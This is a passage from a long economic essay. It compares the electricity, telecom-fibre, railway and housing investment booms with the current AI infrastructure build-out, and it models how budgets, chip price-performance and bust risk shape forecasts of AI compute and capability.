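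Utilities blamed the government for the slow recovery. A 1935 law limited holding companies to regional groups, and federal projects such as the Tennessee Valley Authority competed with private suppliers. Time's *Booms and Bogs* reports that the industry complained these policies had made it almost impossible to sell new securities, but also that investors had just bought more than $160 million of utility bonds in a month. A later Time article, *Integration Inches Forward*, names as obstacles the overvalued assets still on many holding companies' books and uncertainty about how the government would break the companies up.

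Politics can't explain the collapse itself, since construction reached its lowest point two years before the 1935 law. Politics, plant left over from the 1920s and wartime restrictions may each explain part of the slow recovery. Total construction spending did not pass its 1930 level until 1947. Spending by the investor-owned companies, adjusted for higher building costs, did not pass its 1930 level until 1948.

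### Cheaper power through the Depression

American households paid about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity in 1930, 5.5 cents in 1933 and 3.8 cents in 1940. Consumer prices fell by more than a fifth between 1930 and 1933, so electricity became more expensive relative to other goods during the slump. By 1940 it was about a quarter cheaper than in 1930 after inflation. Part of that drop came from higher use rather than lower rates, because households had bought refrigerators and other appliances and utilities charged less for each extra block of power.

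Fuel use is a better measure of engineering progress. Power stations burned roughly 3 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1920, 1.6 in 1930 and a little over 1.3 in 1940. Coal use per kilowatt-hour fell about 6% a year in the 1920s and about 2% a year in the 1930s.

Efficiency improved even though spending on new power stations had fallen by more than 90%. Utilities run their newest, most efficient machines first and use old ones only when demand is high. With demand down, they could leave the old machines idle, which raised average efficiency without any new investment. That gain was limited, and further progress had to wait for new plants. The bust slowed the fall in costs but did not reverse it, as Wright's law would predict.

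### Why factories took decades to benefit

According to Devine, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this slow spread to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s.

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine turned long steel shafts that ran under the ceiling, and leather belts connected them to the machines. The whole system turned all day, however few machines were working, and friction used up between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Manufacturers electrified in three steps:

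- They replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.
- They divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft.
- They gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether.

The second step typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total. The third step removed the overhead shafts, so a factory could arrange its machines in the order of production, move materials with cranes and let in more light. Engineers at the time reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same workers, machinery and floor space.

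Separate motors were expensive because they required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and cheap power from utilities became widely available only in the 1910s. David and Wright give more weight to the old factories, which still worked too well to be worth replacing. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $80 in running costs, while a new electric one would make it for $65 plus $25 to pay for the building, or $90 in total. The owner keeps the old factory. Once it wears out, rebuilding it on the old plan would bring the total to $105, so the owner chooses electricity. Factories therefore switched as they came due for replacement, or when demand grew enough to justify new ones, as it did in the 1920s.

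Productivity in manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, grew less than 1% a year for about three decades and then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and output per unit of capital rose most where factories electrified most. Changes in the labour market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more selectively and reorganising jobs.

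Electric companies could collect only a small part of these gains. Power still made up only a few per cent of costs for a manufacturer whose output rose by a quarter, and state regulators limited what electric companies could charge. Most of the benefit went to manufacturers, their workers and their customers.

### How the fall in power costs ended

A steam plant burns fuel to boil water and uses the steam to spin a turbine. Morehouse reports that around 1950 the average American plant used 15,500 British thermal units (Btu) of heat to deliver a kilowatt-hour, and the best used 9,400. A kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 Btu, so the average plant turned 22% of its heat into electricity and the best turned 36%. At 1950 coal prices, fuel cost about 0.36 cents per kilowatt-hour in the average plant and 0.22 cents in the best.

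Utilities could go on cutting costs for years just by building more plants like the best ones. Morehouse noted that the gap between average and best would shrink, and the savings with it. After that, further progress depended on improving the best plants, which face a physical limit:

highest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of cooling water ÷ temperature of steam)

Both temperatures are measured in kelvin, starting from absolute zero. With steam at 540°C and cooling water at 30°C, the limit is 1 − 303 ÷ 813, or 63%. Losses in the boiler and turbine kept the best plants at about 40%. Raising the steam to 650°C lifts the limit only to 67%, but ordinary steel weakens and corrodes at such temperatures, and the alloys that withstand them are expensive. Utilities tried hotter steam around 1960 and mostly went back to about 540°C. The average plant reached about 33% efficiency in the 1960s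 and hardly improved for the rest of the century.

At about the same time, utilities stopped gaining much from larger equipment. For decades, state-regulated monopolies had used ever larger equipment to lower the cost of each unit of electricity, an arrangement that Technology Stories' *fifteen years later whither restructuring in the american electric utility system* calls the "utility consensus". By the late 1960s manufacturers were selling generators of around 1,000 megawatts, but these broke down more often than smaller ones, which offset much of the saving.

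The historian Hirsh argues that this stagnation left the industry unable to cope with the shocks of the 1970s. Most managers didn't recognise the problem, or didn't want to believe it, and concentrated on finance and public relations. Fuel prices and interest rates then rose sharply. Utilities hoped nuclear plants would restore the old trend, but the plants raised costs instead. The price households paid rose from about 2.2 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1970 to 5.4 cents in 1980, somewhat faster than inflation.

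Physics caused only part of that increase, but if efficiency had still been rising, it would have offset some of the extra fuel cost, as it had in earlier decades. The limit also applied to only one kind of machine. From the 1990s, plants that combined a gas turbine with a steam turbine reached efficiencies well above 50%, but utilities had waited about twenty years for them. An extrapolation of the cost trend made in 1930 would have held for four decades, despite the Depression, but one made in 1968 would have failed almost at once.

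### Did internet traffic double every hundred days?

During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, companies laid optical fibre, glass strands that carry data as pulses of light, across the United States and under the oceans. Many justified the expense with the mistaken claim that internet traffic doubled every three months or every hundred days. Andrew Odlyzko, who had disproved the claim during the boom, later linked it to the internet provider UUNet and its owner, the telephone company WorldCom, in a message headed *off-topic* to a mailing list of network engineers. He was studying how the belief had spread when he wrote the message.

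Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by 2^(365 ÷ 100), or 12.6, each year. The table compares that rate with estimates that Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman made of traffic on the main American networks. A terabyte is a trillion bytes.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If it had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
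| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claim had once been true. Traffic grew about 90-fold over 1995 and 1996, doubling about every 110 days, but before and after those two years it roughly doubled every year. By the end of 2000, the claim would have overstated traffic more than a thousandfold.

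Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error, as Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth*. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold in six years. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, each would have averaged 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and they were connected for less than an hour a day.

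Nobody had good data to check the claim against. The US government published traffic figures while it funded the main network, but private companies took over in 1995 and kept theirs secret. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, says reliable growth figures took five years to appear. Its own estimate of growth in the later 1990s was even lower, a doubling every 12 to 18 months. Still, Coffman and Odlyzko published their first estimate in October 1998, well before investment peaked.

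The error made spare capacity look scarce. If a company has ten times the capacity it needs and traffic doubles every year, the spare capacity lasts 3.3 years, because log₂ 10 = 3.3. If traffic doubles every 100 days, it lasts 11 months, and the company should already be building more. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic growth proved American fibre would be unable to meet demand within a few years. Reed Hundt, the former head of the US telecommunications regulator, repeated the claim in a book that year. Odlyzko also quotes the head of London's main internet exchange, who said that traffic there doubled "every hundred days or so", which suggests that even people who ran networks believed the 100-day figure.

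Odlyzko used the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States to test whether congestion was holding demand back, as a defender of the claim could argue. The link was badly congested at the end of 1998, when the network tripled its capacity. Traffic jumped briefly and then returned to its old growth rate. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic on the link grew 88% a year and capacity grew 165% a year, so the share of the link in use fell by about four-fifths. Part of the spare capacity was useful, since lightly loaded networks respond faster.

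### Unused fibre and bankruptcies

American telecommunications companies spent about $118 billion on capital investment in 2000, roughly double the 1996 amount, but less than $60 billion in 2003. Spending hadn't returned to the 2000 level by 2022, even before adjusting for inflation. These totals include telephone and mobile networks as well as long-distance fibre, where the overbuilding was worst.

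Estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share of long-distance fibre in use at around 5% or less. This was less wasteful than it sounds, because most of the cost of a fibre route is in digging the trench and buying the equipment at each end. Companies therefore laid many more strands than they needed to avoid digging again later.

Better equipment added to the glut. Engineers had learned to send several colours of light down one optical fibre at once, each carrying its own data. A system with 8 colours at 2.5 billion bits a second each carries 20 billion in total. One with 80 colours at 10 billion each carries 800 billion, so a company that made this upgrade got 40 times the capacity from the same fibre. This fall in unit costs made the bust worse for the builders, because their rivals could meet years of growth in demand without laying another cable.

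Many companies had borrowed heavily because they expected traffic to grow. Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, owing around $40 billion, after admitting that it had falsified its accounts. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time. For a while the fraud hid how little WorldCom was earning, but honest companies that had built for the same traffic, such as Williams Communications, failed too.

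### Traffic and prices after the crash

The telecommunications bust barely affected internet traffic. *Internet Traffic Growth*, which Odlyzko wrote after the bubble burst, reports that traffic was still close to doubling every year. He expected the long-distance networks to remain a commodity business, in which sellers compete mainly on price.

Industry estimates of the price of internet transit (what a network pays a larger one to carry its traffic) show no break either. The price for one million bits a second was about $1,200 a month in 1998, $200 in 2002 and $5 in 2010, so it fell about 36% a year before 2002 and 37% a year afterwards. These are typical quoted prices, and some sellers were probably charging less than their full costs around 2002, but shrinking margins can't account for a 240-fold fall over twelve years.

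Chips and fibre both kept getting cheaper after 2001. The fibre companies' suppliers had already developed equipment that let each strand carry more data, and customers kept buying it, in smaller quantities, from the manufacturers that survived.

### Who gained from the leftover fibre, and who paid

New owners had bought the bankrupt companies' networks for so little that they could run them profitably at low prices. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought a majority of Global Crossing for $250 million, a small fraction of the billions spent building it. Google began buying unused fibre in the mid-2000s to link its data centres, and the video services that emerged around then paid much less to move data than they would have a few years earlier.

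It is hard to say how much the overbuilding contributed, since transit prices had been falling just as fast before the crash. Without the glut, companies would have dug more trenches in the 2000s, but they would have used the same improving equipment. The unused fiber probably made some uses of the internet possible a few years earlier. The electronics that companies installed in 1999 and 2000 were worth far less, because newer equipment soon replaced them. Odlyzko pointed out that firms were still selling undersea capacity on 25-year contracts, even though traffic was growing fast enough to make a link too small within about three years.

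Shareholders and lenders bore most of the losses from the telecommunications boom. WorldCom's shareholders lost everything, and its bondholders recovered a little over a third of what they were owed. Equipment makers such as Lucent lost both orders and the money they had lent to their customers. Several hundred thousand telecommunications workers lost their jobs.

The surplus was also in the wrong place for most households, because it ran between cities. Homes still relied on telephone wires and cable television lines, which the boom had improved much less. Only a small minority of Americans had a fast connection at home in 2000. Telephone and cable companies spent new money over the following decade to upgrade those local lines.

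## How closely does the AI build-out resemble those booms?

The table sets the railway, electricity and telecommunications booms beside AI, and adds American home building before the 2008 financial crisis.

The housing, telecommunications and AI shares come from Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. The American railway share comes from an October 2025 article by Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox, which Advisor Perspectives republished.

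| Boom, and what the figures count | Peak share of GDP | Years from take-off to peak | Fall after the peak | Main source of funds | Life of the assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways: construction | 7.3% (1847) | 3 | 70% by 1850 | Shareholders, paying in instalments | Decades |
| US railways: capital expenditure, but new track for timing and fall | Nearly 6% (early 1870s) | About 6 | More than 70%, 1871–75 | Bonds and shares | Decades |
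| US electricity: utilities' construction | About 1.2% of national income (1920s) | 4, then a six-year plateau | 81%, 1930–33 | Bonds and shares, often through holding companies | Decades |
| US telecommunications: capital expenditure | 1.2% (2000) | 4 | About half by 2003 | Debt and shares | Fibre decades, electronics a few years |
| US housing: home building | 6.6% (2005) | About 10 | 55% by the end of 2008, as a share of GDP | Mortgages | Decades |
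| AI: hyperscalers' capital expenditure | 1.4% in 2025, 3.1% expected in 2027 | 3 so far | – | Company cash, increasingly debt | Chips 3–6 years, buildings decades |

Take-off means the last year before rapid growth, and choosing that year is partly a matter of judgement. The falls are only roughly comparable, because some are measured in money, one in miles of track and one as a share of GDP. Electricity's fall would look smaller as a share of GDP, because GDP also fell after 1930.

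The peak shares differ about sixfold, so AI's share of GDP is a weak guide to how much of the boom remains. Bank of America Institute reads AI spending as "late cycle" because it is near the upper end of past concentrated booms. By the figures above, AI spending is near the upper end when compared with electricity and telecommunications, but not with railways or housing.

### Why published comparisons disagree

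The investor Paul Kedrosky compared AI with earlier booms in July 2025. Fox, the venture capitalist Tunguz and Slok have since published their own comparisons, as has the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026).

| Author and date | AI | US railways | US telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kedrosky, July 2025 | 1.2% (2025) | 6% (peak) | 1% (peak, dated 2020) |
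| Fox, October 2025 | 1.3% (2025) | Nearly 6% (early 1870s) | 4.6% (2000, all information technology) |
| Tunguz, November 2025 | 1.6% (dated 2024) | 6.0% (1870) | 1.2% (2000) |
| Slok, August 2026 | 1.4% (2025) | – | 1.2% (2000) |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | 3.6% (projected average, 2025–32) | 2.2% (average, 1870–90) | 1.1% (average, 1996–2003) |

Two of the dates look wrong. American telecommunications companies spent less in 2020 than the $118 billion they spent in 2000, and the economy had doubled in size, so their share of GDP in 2020 was below 0.6%. Kedrosky's 1% fits the earlier boom much better. Tunguz's 1.6% is $500 billion divided by $30.5 trillion, the figure he gives elsewhere for 2025 GDP, so it seems to describe 2025. For 2024, Fox cites an estimate of only 0.8%.

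Fox's 4.6% covers computers, software and communications equipment across the whole economy. By that measure, the late-1990s boom was several times the size of the 2025 AI boom, though telecommunications alone was slightly smaller than the AI boom.

Estimates for AI also vary with whether the analyst includes a multiplier, an allowance for the extra spending that investment sets off elsewhere. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Kedrosky mentions a figure of about 2% of GDP that includes one, but Fortune (2025) reported nearly 2% as the size of AI spending "by itself". The usual railway figures include no multiplier, so the comparable figure for AI is 1.2%.

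The choice of economy to compare spending with matters as much. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expects the world to spend $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than 80% of it in the United States. Spending in the United States would then be about 2% of US GDP. The world total would be 2.5% of US GDP, or about 0.7% of world output.

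Fox estimated that AI spending had risen by 1% of GDP since 2023, while official investment in information technology had risen by only 0.4%. He thought imports explained most of the gap. But the official figures count imported computers as investment and subtract imports separately, so there are probably better explanations. One is that his AI figure extrapolates from Nvidia's revenue, which includes sales abroad. Another is that some companies may have paid for AI by buying less of other technology.

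### Peaks and averages

Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison is the only one of the five that puts AI investment above railway investment. He averages each boom over its whole length, so his railway average covers 21 years, including the slump after 1873, while his AI average covers eight years of expected boom. British railway investment averaged 3.7% of GDP over the eight years from 1843 to 1850, almost exactly the share he projects for AI.

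Adding up the yearly shares of GDP gives a different ranking. Spending on American railways from 1870 to 1890 totalled about 47% of one year's GDP, compared with a projected 29% for AI by 2032.

The historical averages are unsettled. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft put telecommunications at 0.8% of GDP and interstate highways at 1.6%, but by September his estimates for both were about 1.1%. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), he told an interviewer that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

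His AI figure is based on a construction scenario rather than company budgets. It assumes that builders complete 183 gigawatts of new American data centres by 2032, more than three times what exists now. The average share rose from 2.8% in March to 3.6% in September, and The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet* reports 3.2% after a revision in October. AI would be the largest boom in American history only if that construction goes ahead and the comparison leaves out housing, whose share was above 5% from 2002 to 2005.

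### How fast a pause would erode capacity

Railway owners had to replace worn rails, but their cuttings, bridges and tunnels lasted for generations. Fox notes that people still use some railway infrastructure from 1873 and fibre from the late 1990s, and he doubts that a 2025 chip will be much use even a decade later. Kedrosky likewise says of data centres that "we aren’t building century-long infrastructure". Van Nieuwerburgh's typical 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment. Only the remaining third, spent on buildings and power connections, is likely to outlast several generations of chips.

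Even so, capacity wouldn't shrink at once if companies stopped buying. When a stock of chips triples every year, as it did in 2025, two thirds of it is less than a year old. If every chip lasts *L* years and purchases stop completely, the share of the stock lost after *t* years is

3^−(L − t)

| Years without purchases | Lost if chips last 6 years | Lost if chips last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 11% |
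| 2 | 1% | 33% |
| 3 | 4% | 100% |
| 4 | 11% | 100% |
| 5 | 33% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

The example is extreme, since some companies would keep buying, but it shows how much depends on how long the chips last. If they last six years, the industry could stop buying for three years and lose almost no capacity, but if they last three, it would lose a third of its capacity in two years. A railway or fibre network would hardly have shrunk in either period.

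A recovery would cost less for chips than for railway track because computing power keeps getting cheaper. If price-performance keeps improving 49% a year, replacing a chip's computing power after six years costs about 9% of the original price. At the slower long-run rate for GPUs, 33% a year, it costs about 18%. By contrast, a mile of British railway cost about the same to build after the Railway Mania as before it.

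Cheaper new chips hurt the owners of older ones, so AI resembles telecommunications more than railways. Internet traffic roughly doubled every year after 2000 while the price of carrying it fell by more than a third a year, so revenue from that traffic would have grown only about 28% a year. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that AI companies need about $3.7 trillion of yearly revenue by 2032 for investors to earn their expected return, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. Reaching that from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of roughly $100 billion would require growth of about 80% a year. If the price of computing fell by a third each year, as its cost has recently, companies would have to sell about 2.7 times as much of it each year as the year before.

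### Richer buyers, and how far they could retreat

The hyperscalers began with large profits from advertising, software and online shopping, whereas a railway company of 1845 had no income until its line opened. In 2020 the five largest hyperscalers spent 38% of their operating cash flow on capital projects, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). The share reached 69% in 2025, and the companies' forecasts imply 113% for 2026.

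Those profits could sustain much of the spending if lenders withdrew, a safeguard that earlier booms lacked. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about 14% more than their operating cash flow. If the four went back to spending 69% of that cash flow, capital expenditure would drop by about 40%. That would be a severe cut, but smaller than any in the first table.

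Spending could fall further than this suggests, because the cloud companies' own income would drop if AI developers ran short of investors' money. Oracle is less able to absorb such a drop. Fox found that Oracle's capital expenditure over four quarters was 46.5% of its revenue, a higher share than WorldCom's ever was in the 1990s.

Other builders are closer to the railway promoters. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will fund more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' computing from 2025 to 2028. He thinks debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of the buildings and power equipment. If debt covers 75%, a 25% fall in a site's value wipes out its owner's stake. Railway shareholders who had paid only a tenth of a share's price were even more exposed, but they could lose only what they had promised to pay, whereas a data-centre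 owner's losses can pass to banks and private lenders.

### What housing shows about larger shares

Home building made up 6.6% of US GDP in 2005, about twice the share analysts expect hyperscalers to spend at their peak. A modern economy can therefore devote 6.6% of GDP to one kind of asset. But at 70% annual growth, AI spending would rise from 2% of GDP to that level in only about two and a half years.

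The housing boom was also easier for the economy to absorb than its size suggests, because it added only 2.2 percentage points to a share of GDP that was already above 4%. Slok calculates that data centres will have added 2.5 points between 2023 and 2027. The rest of the economy has to make room for such an increase by consuming less, investing less in other things or borrowing from abroad.

Slok expects AI spending to rise by 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year from 2025 to 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing in its fastest phase and 0.15 for telecommunications. British railway spending rose much faster than any of these, by about two points a year from 1844 to 1847. Slok warns that AI spending could fall as fast as it rose. In his figures, housing fell even faster than it had risen, losing 3.2 points in less than three years.

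Tunguz's ranking includes larger shares, such as 37.8% for the Second World War and 7.7% for the New Deal. Those are government spending, which doesn't have to earn a return, so they are weak evidence of what private investors will fund.

### What a few famous booms can establish

Spending fell by about half or more in all five completed booms in the first table. This is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because people remember these booms largely for ending badly. Suppose there had been twenty booms of similar size, of which five crashed. Using Laplace's rule of succession, someone who knew only about the five crashes would put the chance that the next boom crashes at 6 ÷ 7, or 86%, while someone who knew about all twenty booms would put it at 6 ÷ 22, or 27%. Nobody has a complete list of large investment booms, so the real proportion that crashed is unknown.

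Some large build-outs faded without a crash. By Tunguz's figures, American spending on interstate highways peaked at 2.0% of GDP in 1964, a larger share than telecommunications ever reached. Construction continued into the 1970s and slowed as the network neared completion. Fuel taxes paid for most of it, so funding didn't depend on shareholders' confidence. This supports the idea that the source of funding affects how a build-out ends, but one case can't rule out other explanations, such as Congress having fixed the network plan in advance.

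Five booms are also too few to group by their features. AI resembles telecommunications in its short-lived equipment and several of the booms in its supplier lending, but none of the five had rich buyers as AI does. Each combination of features has at most one precedent, so people can choose the comparison that suits their view. *AI Capex in Historical Context*, an unsigned online reference page, observes that optimists compare AI to railways or electrification, while pessimists compare it to telecommunications.

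Past booms are more useful for disproving general claims than for forecasting. The railways show that a technology can be as useful as its promoters said while its investors do badly, and electricity shows that construction can collapse while customers keep paying. Neither case gives a probability or date for a fall in AI spending. The time from take-off to peak also varied, with British railway spending peaking after three years and American home building after about ten.

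## How should forecasts of AI compute treat budgets and unit costs?

Past booms can't reliably predict when AI spending will fall, so a forecast has to allow for a fall in any year, which is hard to do with a single growth rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on AI that surpasses humans, multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms into one rate of about 10 times a year. Compute grows about 4 times a year, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for algorithms. Over four years, the combined rate gives a 10,000-fold increase. If budgets supply three quarters of the growth in compute and then stop growing, the rate falls to about 3.5 times a year and the four-year increase to about 160-fold.

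A forecaster can keep the two trends apart with this procedure:

1. Choose one kind of spending, such as the amortised cost of the largest training run, and keep to it throughout.
2. Extend price-performance at its past rate, with a range that widens each year.
3. Express the budget as a share of GDP and set a ceiling on that share.
4. Write several budget scenarios, with a chance of a bust in each year.
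5. Multiply budget by price-performance in every scenario.

### Extending price-performance

The table applies Farmer and Lafond's error formula to Epoch AI's growth rate of 1.49 times a year, using three years of data and the volatility typical of a technology that improves this fast. The range covers one standard deviation either way.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.0–2.2× |
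| 2 | 2.2× | 1.2–4.0× |
| 3 | 3.3× | 1.5–7.2× |
| 4 | 4.9× | 1.9–13× |

The range widens quickly because three years of data are a poor guide to the long-run rate. With twenty years of data and the same volatility, the four-year range would be 2.4 to 10. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, which would widen both ranges.

The average rate hides differences between buyers. Google's TPU v6e gives more performance per dollar than the average purchase, according to Epoch AI, partly because Nvidia earns a higher margin on its chips. A developer that switched to cheaper chips would get a one-time increase in FLOP per dollar, which forecasters shouldn't extrapolate as a trend.

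Forecasts of how much AI people can use need a different unit from forecasts of how large a model developers can train. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Ceilings and scenarios for budgets

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Four more years of fourfold growth would take its spending above $10 trillion a year, more than a quarter of US GDP.

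Capping the budget as a share of GDP rules out such results. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027 and lasts 90 days. Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rule, it needs chips worth about $13 billion, or 0.04% of US GDP. If no developer will devote chips worth more than 1% of GDP to one run, the budget can grow at most 2.3-fold a year for four years. At that rate, compute for the largest run would grow about 140-fold over the four years. A 2% ceiling would allow twice as much compute.

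The next table omits the ceiling to compare how much each trend matters. It gives the increase in compute over four years for four budget paths and three rates of improvement in price-performance.

| Budget | Size of budget after four years | Compute, at 1.3× a year | Compute, at 1.49× a year | Compute, at 1.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5× a year | 150× | 430× | 740× | 1,250× |
| Grows 1.5× a year | 5× | 14× | 25× | 42× |
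| Stays flat | 1× | 2.9× | 4.9× | 8.4× |
| Halves once, then stays flat | 0.5× | 1.4× | 2.5× | 4.2× |

If the recent trend continued, developers would get 740 times the compute, but the cost of the largest run would rise 150-fold, from $1 billion to $150 billion. A 90-day run at that price would need about $1.9 trillion of chips, roughly 5% of US GDP, while a nine-month run at the same price would need about $630 billion.

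Raising the rate of price-performance improvement from 1.3 to 1.7 changes the result about threefold, and varying it across the full range in the first table changes the result only about sevenfold. Varying the budget path changes the result about 300-fold, so a forecaster with limited time should work mostly on the budget path.

Over twenty years, price-performance matters more than the budget. Price-performance would end up more than 200 times higher if it improved 1.7-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold, while a ceiling of 1% of GDP would limit the budget to about 45 times its 2027 level.

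### The chance of a bust

A bust would probably end rapid growth before a ceiling did, and compute forecasts depend heavily on when it starts. Suppose the budget grows 3.5-fold a year until a bust halves it, then stays flat, while price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year throughout. The last two columns give the chance of each outcome if a bust has a 10% or a 25% chance of starting in any year.

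| Bust comes in | Budget after four years | Compute after four years | Chance, at 10% a year | Chance, at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.5× | 2.5× | 10% | 25% |
| Year 2 | 1.75× | 9× | 9% | 19% |
| Year 3 | 6× | 30× | 8% | 14% |
| Year 4 | 21× | 106× | 7% | 11% |
| None of these years | 150× | 740× | 66% | 32% |

If the trend has a 10% chance of ending each year, the median outcome is still 740-fold growth; at 25%, it is 30-fold. By Laplace's rule, a trend that has lasted six years has a 12.5% chance of ending in the next one. Nobody can measure the true figure, and anyone who thinks the risk rises as companies borrow more should use a higher one. Publishing only a median hides how much it depends on this judgement.

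### What would soften a stop

If spending fell, installed chips would keep running and new purchases would still add to them. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If spending stayed flat and no chips wore out, the stock would grow about ninefold over the next four years, because each year's money would buy better chips. If spending halved and stayed there, it would still grow fivefold. If chips lasted only three years, the stock would grow sevenfold with flat spending and 3.5-fold with halved spending.

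Developers could also move chips from other work to final training runs. These runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing spending in 2024, so a developer in that position could triple its largest run by raising that share to 30%. It would then have fewer chips for experiments.

A glut of chips would help developers that still had money, but not those that had run out. If rents fell by half, a developer whose budget had also fallen by half could rent as many chip-hours as before, and the chips' owners would bear the loss.

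A developer can increase the compute in one training run by giving it a larger share of its computing or by renting hardware at lower prices, but both gains are limited. The share can't keep tripling because it can't exceed 100%, and rents can't keep halving because owners still have to pay for electricity.

### How long a slowdown could last

If leading developers' training systems become about 3.55 times as powerful each year from 2022 to 2028, they will be 2,000 times as powerful by the end of that period. If budgets then stop growing and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase will take 22 years, until about 2050.

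The case for a stop around then rests on cost. If the cost of a training system is $25 billion in 2026 and grows 2.35-fold each year, it will reach about $140 billion in 2028 and $760 billion in 2030. A very large company might raise $140 billion for a system before knowing what it would earn. To raise $760 billion, it would probably need AI that already did a large share of the world's work. Developers may also run short of new text to train on by then, and the next 2,000-fold increase would then improve models less than the last one did.

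The 22 years could be shorter if budgets kept growing slowly as AI spread through the economy. Growth of 10% a year would cut the wait to about 18 years. Competition could also push down chipmakers' margins. If margins made up 60% of a system's price and fell to zero, compute per dollar would rise 2.5-fold, which would shorten the wait by less than three years.

The wait could also be longer, because flat budgets might leave less money for chip research. If price-performance improved only 1.2-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 42 years. The calculation assumes that AI never earns enough to restart rapid budget growth, and critics dispute this assumption more than the arithmetic.

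### What less compute would do to AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay more capable AI. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

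In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. After a while, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple, *r*, of the growth rate of experimental compute. If developers always split their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then on a logarithmic scale

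growth in horizon = *e* × (1 + *r*) × growth in research compute

Here *e* is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra training compute. Whitfill and colleagues put *e* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *r*, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. The horizon then doubles in about seven months if research compute quadruples every year, and in nearly 14 months if research compute only doubles every year.

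Almost half of the multiplier comes from algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects capability gains to depend more on algorithmic progress if companies cut investment sharply. In this model, algorithmic progress could not make up for the lost compute, because a smaller budget would also pay for fewer experiments.

Under the model, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups, and for 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too little data for their size. The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider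 the test decisive.

One forecast of OpenAI's compute treats budgets and unit costs separately. It estimates past research compute from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, it uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. The projected compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows.

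On that path, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. Agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would be delayed by one year and one due in 2032 by four.

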